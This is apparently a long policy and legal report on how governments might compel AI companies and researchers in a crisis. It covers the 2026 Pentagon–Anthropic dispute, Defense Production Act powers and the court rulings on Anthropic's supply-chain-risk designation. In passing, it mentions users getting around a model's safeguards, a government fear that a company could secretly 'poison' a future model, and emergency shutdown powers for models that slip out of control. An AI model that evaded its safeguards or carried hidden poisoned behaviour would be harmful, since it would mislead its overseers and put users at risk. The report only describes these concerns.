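# State compulsion of AI researchers and companies in a crisis

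## What does it mean for a state to compel AI companies and researchers?

On 24 February 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, until that Friday to open Claude to unrestricted military use, and the company refused. It stood to lose its contract by refusing, and officials had also threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, according to Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

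Compulsion means using legal force, or the credible threat of it, to make a company or person act, or stop acting, when they would otherwise refuse. The February ultimatum was an attempt at compulsion, whether or not the legal threats would have held up in court. An AI company is a more unusual target than a steel mill because much of what a government might want from it consists of computer files or people's skills.

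### What the company has

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that a thief with the weight file can use the model immediately, and adapt it by further training, without doing any research. A government that obtained the weights could do the same.

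A company that hands over its model weights to the state still has them, unlike the owner of a truck requisitioned by an army. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) therefore argues against using the DPA on models at all, because the law exists to secure scarce materials. Advanced chips might count as scarce, it argues, but software that anyone can copy does not. The company does lose control over how its weights are used. It cannot see what happens to the state's copy, and a court that later sided with the company would have a hard time making sure that every copy was gone.

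Running a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and training one takes more. Companies get much of this computing capacity from cloud providers, so a government may have to compel two firms to gain control of one model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also describes how a government might use compelled contracts to tie up so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities.) The government would not have to nationalise any company. The paper adds that lawyers dispute whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) extends that far in practice.

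Then there are the limits on what the model may do, which come in two forms that people often run together. Usage terms are contract conditions that say what a customer may not do with a model. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trained safeguards are limits that the company puts into the model itself by training, so that the model turns down certain requests whatever the contract says. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, builds a legal analysis on this difference. Two lawyers can strike out a usage term in an afternoon and the weights stay exactly as they were. To remove a trained safeguard, somebody has to do more training, and do it well enough that the model still works afterwards. (Companies also run monitoring software around their models to catch misuse. It sits on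 the company's servers and does not travel with the weights.)

The last asset is the staff. Tacit knowledge is skill held by people and teams that nobody has fully written down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as one part of a wider stock of know-how, spread over code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Some of this know-how is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. But a training recipe is of little use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. How long a captured model stays useful also depends on know-how. By the RAND study's figures, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A government that took the weights and lost the researchers would have a good model, but competitors would soon overtake it.

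### Six demands

A government can want six different things from such a company, and the legal position is different for each.

1. Priority access to an existing model or to computing capacity. During a large cyberattack, for example, the military's requests run first and commercial customers wait. The product is the one everybody else gets.
2. Use without the usage terms. The model stays as it is and the company drops its conditions. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, put the February demand this way, asking for Anthropic's model "for all lawful purposes" in a post that Zeale reproduced.
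3. Retraining. The company changes the model itself, for instance by training out its refusal to pick targets without human approval. Rozenshtein's nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones.
4. Handover of the weights and the means to run them. A defence ministry has the company copy the weights into the ministry's own data centre, along with the software that serves the model and, if need be, the chips. After that the company can neither watch the use nor switch it off.
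5. Assignment of named staff. An intelligence agency lists a dozen engineers and tells them where to report on Monday. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic has already placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations. There the company agreed. Under the fifth demand neither the company nor the engineers have a choice.
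6. Orders to stop, stay or keep silent. A government has a company withdraw a model, bars a researcher from leaving the country, or forbids an engineer to tell colleagues about a flaw.

The sixth demand already has clear cases. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who considered this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights. An example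 of an order to stay comes from China, where authorities in Beijing told Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two founders of the AI company Manus, in March 2026 that they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

The demands also differ in how much they depend on the cooperation of unwilling people. Officials can check whether a model is offline, whether a founder is still in Beijing, and whether a weight file has arrived and runs. Retraining and assigned research are harder to check, because only someone with similar skills can tell whether the person doing the work is really trying.

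In practice, the demands can be hard to tell apart. An Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News Service left unclear whether the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its contract language or to adapt the model "without built-in safety limits". Changing the contract is the second demand and adapting the model is the third, and Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal case is considerably weaker for the third.

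### From contract to conscription

A state can request or command any of the six, and what happens to someone who refuses shows which it is.

A company that refuses a government contract loses only that business. Anthropic's chief executive accepted this in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), calling it "the Department's prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision". When the state applies pressure, refusal is still lawful, but the state penalizes it in other ways. A supply-chain risk designation, the finding that a supplier endangers government systems, bars the supplier's products from those systems. In September 2026, for example, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

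An order creates a legal duty, so refusing it is illegal. Because the DPA carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects a company that receives a DPA order to comply under protest and go straight to court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. Anthropic did the first of these in June. It received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the same day that it was removing the models and that it thought the government was wrong.

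In a seizure, officials take the weights, the data centre or the whole firm, even if the owner refuses. The owner can sue afterwards. Conscription applies to individuals. An engineer who objects to an order against their company can resign and is then no longer bound by it. A conscripted engineer doesn't have this option, because leaving is an offence for which the engineer is personally punished, typically with prison.

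The February ultimatum combined three of these. Ending the contract was a contractual remedy, the designation was pressure, and invoking the DPA would have meant an order. The milder steps have more force because the harsher ones are available. Rozenshtein quotes the former judge James Baker as saying that having a legal power sometimes gives the government enough leverage that it never has to use it.

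Official documents are a poor guide to whether a state is compelling a company. A US executive order of June 2026 set up what it calls a voluntary channel for frontier companies to give the government access to new models before release. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives nonetheless believe the government expects them to take part. If every company does, outsiders can't tell whether the companies agreed freely or were pressured, because no one has seen what happens to a company that refuses.

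China is even harder to classify. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less reason than Washington to seize an AI company because it can already steer its companies through licensing, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal instructions. The state also pressures individuals directly. After the state planning agency summoned the two founders of Manus to a meeting and questioned them about investment rules, they learned that they could not leave the country. Fortune (2026) noted that Beijing had long held the passports of academics and of executives at state firms, but that its reach into private AI companies was new. The Cairo Review cautions, however, that "compulsion is not the same as frontier performance", since a laboratory that loses its best researchers can fall behind however much computing power the state gives it.

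### Which crises bring which demands

In a war, the first two demands are likely to come quickly. Once a military depends on a model for cyber operations, targeting or logistics, it will want assured access and the right to override the supplier. The government's argument is strongest here, because elected leaders answer for a war and a supplier that can veto a lawful operation halfway through is itself a hazard. Part of Amodei's reply on autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable for the job, and that a company should not sell a product that endangers the soldiers who use it. A long war would probably bring the fifth demand too, as willing experts ran short.

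If a rival country makes a breakthrough and has a much better model, priority access to the domestic one does little to help the government. It needs to build faster, so it has reason to pool weights and computing power in one project, assign the strongest researchers to it and keep them from leaving. The Cairo Review lists such a breakthrough among the triggers for tighter state control in both capitals, and describes it as possibly the most important one for Beijing.

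A state may order companies to stop when a model is dangerous, whether because outsiders could misuse it or because its makers might lose control of it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments and companies to prepare emergency protocols for loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, a bipartisan bill unveiled in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a model it considers too dangerous (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

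Companies do not necessarily object to the power itself. In its June statement Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It complained that it had received a letter without specifics, over a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that turned up only minor, already known software flaws. If a model is dangerous, a government may also make the reverse of the third demand. In February the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude. In June Anthropic understood the government to be worried that users could get past the limits on Fable. A government with that worry might order a company to train more limits into its model.

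After a theft of weights, a stop order can't recover the stolen copy, so the state's demands shift to protecting what remains. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an earlier RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. That help comes with conditions. For the highest levels of protection for know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Staff who accept such rules as part of a job are bound by contract, but if the government imposes the rules on existing staff and won't let them quit, the rules become orders to stay and keep silent. Moving the weights into a government facility for safekeeping would come close to the fourth demand, even if nobody called it a handover.

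### Safety culture

The organisation that receives these demands has its own ways of dealing with danger. Safety culture means the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger, even when doing so reduces output. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident, and it became popular before anyone had clearly defined it.

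The same group defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Management's part includes setting clear responsibilities, providing enough staff to work without undue haste, and having a stated policy that safety comes before production and project schedules where they conflict. The group wanted individuals to have "an inherently questioning attitude", and warned that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. It also expected every organisation to claim that it already did all this, so the later part of the document lists things an inspector could look for.

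Compulsion affects both managers and engineers. A government customer in a crisis is usually in a hurry, and its legal power makes it hard for managers to put safety ahead of its schedule. An engineer who stops to question an instruction is doing what the 1991 report recommends, but an official may see the pause as a refusal. An order to withdraw a dangerous model instead makes the company put safety ahead of production when it otherwise might not.

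## What can the Defense Production Act force an AI company to do?

The Defense Production Act gives the US government solid authority for the first of the six demands, priority access to a model or to computing power. It is unclear whether officials can also use the Act to remove a company's usage terms, and there are respectable arguments on both sides. The government has a weaker case for forcing a company to retrain a model or hand over its weights. Courts have had few chances to rule on how far the Act goes, so both sides argue mostly from its wording and its regulations.

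Congress passed the Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) guide, traces it to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The Act had seven titles until 1953, when Congress let four lapse, including the powers to requisition property, control prices and settle labour disputes. The three that remain are Title I, the power to command; Title III, under which the government pays companies to expand production; and Title VII, which contains various provisions, including definitions and the power to collect information.

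Congress has also repeatedly widened the meaning of "national defense". In 1950 the term covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. It now also includes energy, space, homeland security, disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so responding to a cyberattack on the power grid would qualify even without a war.

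### Priority and allocation

Section 101 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, packs two powers into one sentence.

The first is priority. The president may require companies to perform contracts that he considers necessary for national defense before any others. A company could defeat this by declining the contract, so the president may also require acceptance, by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance". (A parenthesis excludes contracts of employment, which keeps the clause away from individual engineers.)

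The second power, allocation, lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and how much of them, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense calls for. Congress added the word "services" to this clause in 1991. Without it, officials who wanted to allocate access to something like a hosted AI model would have to call it a material or a facility.

Under the same section, the president may not use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without real hardship in that market. But this subsection covers only materials. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, so the president could argue that he needs no finding to allocate it. That weakens the objection in *Constitutional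 Law and AI Governance* that the Act is for scarce goods and software is not scarce.

Scarcity still matters under the Commerce Department's own rules. According to *Allocation Actions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the department may allocate a service only when priority orders can't meet defence needs or would badly disrupt supplies to the rest of the economy. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that singled out one AI company would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

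Rozenshtein cites Baker's finding that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration did use it during the COVID-19 pandemic, to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. On 30 July 2026, the president found certain recoverable minerals "scarce and critical" in *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (Trump, 2026). A week later, the Commerce Department published an allocation order. According to Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues (2026), it effectively bans exports of shredded battery scrap and tungsten waste without permission for a year from 27 August. The order therefore became binding four weeks after the finding. It restricts where companies may sell something they already have, so it is little help to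 a government that wants a company to make something new.

### How a rated order works

The government routinely uses Title I to place rated orders, which suppliers must put ahead of other work. Before an agency places one, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must determine in writing that the programme the order supports promotes national defense. The president has delegated the powers over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department, which lets the Pentagon use them. Neenan and Nicastro report that the Pentagon puts a rating into virtually every eligible contract, so rated orders are routine for established defence suppliers.

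A rated order must include its rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that it binds the supplier under Part 700 of the Commerce Department's regulations. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. The rating is either DO or DX. A DO order takes priority over all unrated work, and a DX order, which only a few programmes may use, takes priority over DO orders as well.

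Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, officials can demand an answer within six hours if a hazard has already struck, or twelve if one is imminent. A full order book is no excuse, because unrated work has to give way. A company that cannot meet the date must offer the earliest one it can manage. It may refuse the order outright in a few cases, of which three matter for AI:

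- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

These are all defaults that the Commerce Department can override, and a company may rely on them only if it does not discriminate among its customers.

A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, according to the chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025). The fine is trivial for a frontier AI company, but the prison term and the other remedy SkyWater lists are not. The government can ask a court for an injunction, which could make the supplier stop all other work until it has filled the rated orders.

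A company that obeys will probably break contracts with other customers. The Act protects it from their claims for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But Neenan and Nicastro note that the Act doesn't give blanket immunity from claims by injured third parties, citing *Hercules v. United States* (1996). In that case, the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for settling veterans' claims. An AI company that supplied a model for targeting under a rated order might likewise have to defend itself against claims by people the model had harmed, with no promise that the government would pay. Its lawyers would therefore want an indemnity clause in the contract first.

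### A tenth of the chips for 90 days

Take an invented company with 200,000 AI chips. Of these, 120,000 serve customers, 60,000 train the next model and 20,000 are for research. After a cyberattack the government wants a tenth of the total for 90 days, to run the company's existing model over federal networks and look for intruders. It places a DO order for 20,000 chips, around the clock:

20,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 43.2 million chip-hours

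At the company's usual price of $3 per chip-hour, the government owes $129.6 million. The company may not charge more than it charges for comparable unrated orders.

The order requires the company to deliver, but the company chooses where to find the chips. If it takes them from customers, the number of chips serving those customers falls by one sixth, from 120,000 to 100,000. Some customers will get slower service or none, and the liability shield stops them from collecting damages.

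The company might prefer to take the chips from training. Suppose a training run needs 60,000 chips for 120 days, or 7.2 million chip-days. With only 40,000 chips for the first 90 days, the company completes half of that. The other half takes 60 more days on all 60,000 chips, so the model is ready on day 150, 30 days late. Real training runs do not scale this neatly. The government has paid for every chip-hour but owes nothing for the month that competitors have gained. For a company in a close race, that month could be worth much more than $129.6 million.

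The company can ask the Commerce Department for relief if the order causes it exceptional hardship. The department has 25 working days to respond, which is five weeks of the 90 days, and the company normally has to keep complying in the meantime.

If the company rents its chips from a cloud provider, it has to pass the order on. Under the regulation, as published by CustomsMobile, a firm with a rated order for a navigation system must put the same rating on its order for semiconductors, and the semiconductor maker must then put that order first too. The same rule would apply to an AI company and its cloud provider, so the government can reach both firms with one order.

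Suppose the government needs 60,000 chips, more than it can reasonably take from one firm, and three companies have 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000. The Commerce Department could use an allocation order called a set-aside, which makes companies reserve capacity for future rated orders. Setting aside a tenth of each company's chips would reserve 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000. The department would first have to draw up a plan with the percentages, the start and end dates, and the expected effect on civilian customers.

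Another kind of allocation order, the directive, can make a company stop or reduce production of an item, or stop using certain services or facilities, so it would suit the sixth demand. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. A directive might have been another way to do this, but the department would have had to show a shortage for the order to relieve, and it is hard to see what that shortage would have been.

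### Is a model without its usage terms a new product?

In the example, the government used the same product that everyone else gets. The second demand would also require the company to remove its conditions, and the legal dispute is over how to describe the product without them.

By the government's description, the weights and capabilities are the same and only the contract differs. Rozenshtein sees two ways the government could proceed on that basis. It could place a rated order and have the Commerce Department override the company's right to insist on its regular terms. Or it could rely on the allocation clause, since a power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks fit sounds very much like a power to rewrite conditions of use.

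The company would reply that its restrictions are part of the service, because it sells its model only on the condition that customers not use it for mass surveillance. On this view, the government wants a service that the company does not provide, and the Act gives no clear authority to demand one.

The Commerce Department's rules also give the company some help. Under the eCFR text on allocation, a supplier may not impose terms on allocated goods or services that differ from its terms before the order. This rule is presumably meant to stop suppliers from exploiting an order, but it treats the supplier's old terms as the baseline. Part 700 also lets the department refuse to help a buyer who is trying to get around a supplier's regular conditions of business.

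None of this would stop a determined government for long. The department can direct exceptions to the rated-order rules, and it can rewrite Part 700 itself, which it changed as recently as July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. The dispute would then depend on the statute, which is broadly worded. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thinks the statute slightly favours the government because the allocation clause is so sweeping. That seems right, at least for a company whose usage terms have varied between customers. A company that has waived a restriction for an intelligence agency can hardly tell the army that it has no product without that restriction.

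Winning this argument might get the government less than it hoped for, because the trained safeguards would still be in the model.

### Why forced retraining is harder to defend

To remove a model's trained safeguards, the government would have to make the company build a new version of the model. Its power to do so would depend on whether the Act covers products that a company does not already make.

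According to Rozenshtein's account of Baker's research, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hold that the government can force companies to accept contracts for goods outside their ordinary business. The Act's text offers some support for this view, because it lets the president order performance by anyone "capable" of it and doesn't also require that the company be in that line of business. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors, a carmaker, accept contracts for ventilators. But General Motors had already begun preparing to build them with a specialist firm, so the order did not test what happens when a company objects.

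Baker disagrees with the agencies. He argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The department's default rule lets a company turn down an order for an item it does not supply, which fits his reading better than the agencies'.

A newer line of Supreme Court cases helps him too. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive claims a vast power based on vague statutory wording. Rozenshtein points out that the court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government's best answer is that the Defense Production Act was designed to compel companies, so using it this way doesn't stretch a vague statute. That answer is strong for priority access but gets weaker the further an order departs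 from what the company already sells.

The government has a more specific argument in the Act's definitions, which count the development of a critical technology item as a "service". Under that definition, retraining a model could be a service that the company already performs regularly for itself, rather than a new product. A company that already trained special versions of its model for government customers would have trouble replying that it does not do this kind of work. This is probably the government's best textual argument on retraining, and Rozenshtein doubts only whether courts would accept it.

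The closest precedents come from the FBI's dispute with Apple over locked iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable the protections against passcode guessing on a phone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple fought the order, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. In a New York case, a magistrate judge denied the government's request, concluding that it wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

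Both cases arose under the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that fills gaps in procedure by letting courts issue the orders they need to do their work. It contains no power to direct industry. The Defense Production Act does, so the government would have a stronger legal position than the FBI had. But judges would probably still be uncomfortable making a company undo its own design. The FBI wanted Apple to do this with phones that Apple had built so that it couldn't open them. An order to train out a model's refusal to pick targets without human approval would put an AI company in much the same position.

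Apple also argued that forcing a company to write code compels speech. An AI company could argue that training involves editorial choices about what its model will and won't output, and that forced retraining makes the company express values it rejects, but nobody knows whether that argument would win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic curation as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government would presumably answer that it is buying a tool built to a specification, and that soldiers who read the output on a classified network won't mistake it for the company's opinion.

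### Handing over the weights

The third ground for refusing a rated order is that the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. This fits model weights well when a company sells access to a model but has never sold the weight file. There is an exception: a company that has sold some of the items must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold. That limit makes sense for machine parts but not for a weight file, because anybody with one copy can make more.

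As before, the Commerce Department could override the refusal, but the government would then need to show that the Act authorizes its demand. It could argue that weights are among the "materials" it may allocate, since the Act defines the term to include products and technical information that goes with their use. It could add that it is taking nothing away, because the company keeps its own copy. But Title II of the Act once gave the president a power to requisition property, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A court may therefore hesitate to read the same power into the word "allocate".

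The government could get much of the benefit of having the weights without taking them from the company. The Act lets the president allocate facilities, so the government could claim part of a data centre for its own work, on conditions that prevent the company from seeing what the model does there. It would still depend on the company to keep the model running, though, and it may want the weights precisely to end that dependence.

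### Information and voluntary agreements

President Biden is the only president known to have used the Act on frontier AI companies, and he relied on Title VII, its least coercive part. His Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump has since rescinded the order. Republicans had called the reporting rule overreach, and Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth's threat to use Title I went much further. Rozenshtein also thinks Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but does not make every demand under the Act lawful.

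The power to collect information still matters, because officials who want a tenth of a company's chips first have to find out how many it has and what they are used for. They could use a reporting order to learn this, and to learn which usage terms the company has waived and for whom.

Title VII also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies whose cooperation would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA used such agreements to let makers and distributors of medical supplies share information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). AI companies might use one to pool computing power during a cyberattack, or to jointly hold back a dangerous type of model, which none of them would do alone for fear of falling behind the others. Joining is voluntary, but a company that has just heard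 a defense secretary threaten a rival with Title I may feel pressure to join.

### Expiry and reform

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, often for short periods, and has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Congress backdated the 1991 renewal to cover the gap.

The Defense Production Act's latest end date is 11 December 2026. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, moves it there from 30 September. The stopgap funding law, which President Trump signed on 2 September, runs to the same day (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted Senator Mike Rounds as expecting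 one that would last until February or March.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government would lose the general allocation clause, the clause its case on usage terms relies on most. The antitrust protection for voluntary agreements and a subsection of Title I on energy supplies would remain because they are permanent. The Selective Service Act also contains a priority power, which is narrower than the Defense Production Act's but carries a higher maximum penalty of $50,000 and three years in prison.

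A bill in the House, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president can currently use Title I whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, he could use it only for a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. As of mid-August, the Congressional Research Service had found no companion bill in the Senate. If H.R. 7688 does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

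The change would be modest for AI companies. An order in a contract dispute like the one in February would require a declared national emergency, and a company could ask a court to decide whether the order addressed that emergency. But the president declares national emergencies himself, and he could easily declare one in a war or after a major cyberattack. The bill would not settle whether usage terms are part of the product.

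Under the European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, the European Commission can ask companies to prioritise orders for crisis-relevant goods, but only after the member states' governments, acting in the Council, have activated an emergency mode. A company may decline, but if it accepts, it must deliver or risk a fine. Russia's far harsher law of July 2022 lets the government introduce special economic measures in support of military operations abroad and forbids companies, whoever owns them, to refuse state defence contracts for those operations.

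## How can a government get compliance without a production order?

Officials who doubt they would win a case under the Defense Production Act can still make refusal damaging to a company. The company compares what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by complying, and its chance of winning in court is only one factor.

Suppose officials will carry out the threat with probability q, and the company would then win in court with probability w. D is the damage the company suffers before a court rules, which it will seldom get back. F is the further damage if it loses. The expected cost of refusing is:

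q × (D + (1 − w) × F)

In an invented example where q is 50%, w is 80%, D is $1 billion and F is $5 billion, refusing costs an average of 0.5 × ($1 billion + 0.2 × $5 billion), or $1 billion. A company that can comply for less has a financial reason to do so, although its lawyers put its chance of winning at 80%. Even if they were certain to win, refusing would still cost $500 million on average. A quick injunction makes D smaller, so it can protect a company better than a strong case that takes two years.

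A threat is weaker if carrying it out would also hurt the government, because the company will then think the government is less likely to do it. It is also weaker if the company expects to be punished even after it complies. Both problems came up in the Anthropic dispute.

### Exclusion from military contracts

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of that dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

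That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage terms and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so a concession to Anthropic after that would have been an exception to his own directive.

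Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave his ultimatum, with a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February.

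Hegseth threatened both to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude endangered military systems, and to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that those systems could not do without it. Officials had reason to hesitate over a designation, because Claude was then the only model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. A defence official said of the company that "we need them and we need them now". Anthropic could reasonably have guessed that the Pentagon was bluffing. Amodei publicly refused to comply on 26 February.

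The government carried out its threat the next day. At 3:47 p.m., President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude only for payroll to choose between Claude and its work for the Pentagon.

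The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received the letter announcing the determination. The same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic began losing business before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it half to all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

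### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March, 27 days after the posts, Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

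In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin interpreted this as covering covert acts, and a company that openly argues over its contract is not acting covertly. The Pentagon had also failed to follow required procedures. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough, and there was no sign that he had. A Pentagon regulation required the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

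The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. This is a more serious worry, because nobody can read a model's weights and be sure what training has put there. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and the memo attributed that distrust largely to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it the notice and hearing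 that the Constitution required.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. They disagreed mainly about the verbs in the 2018 law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation.

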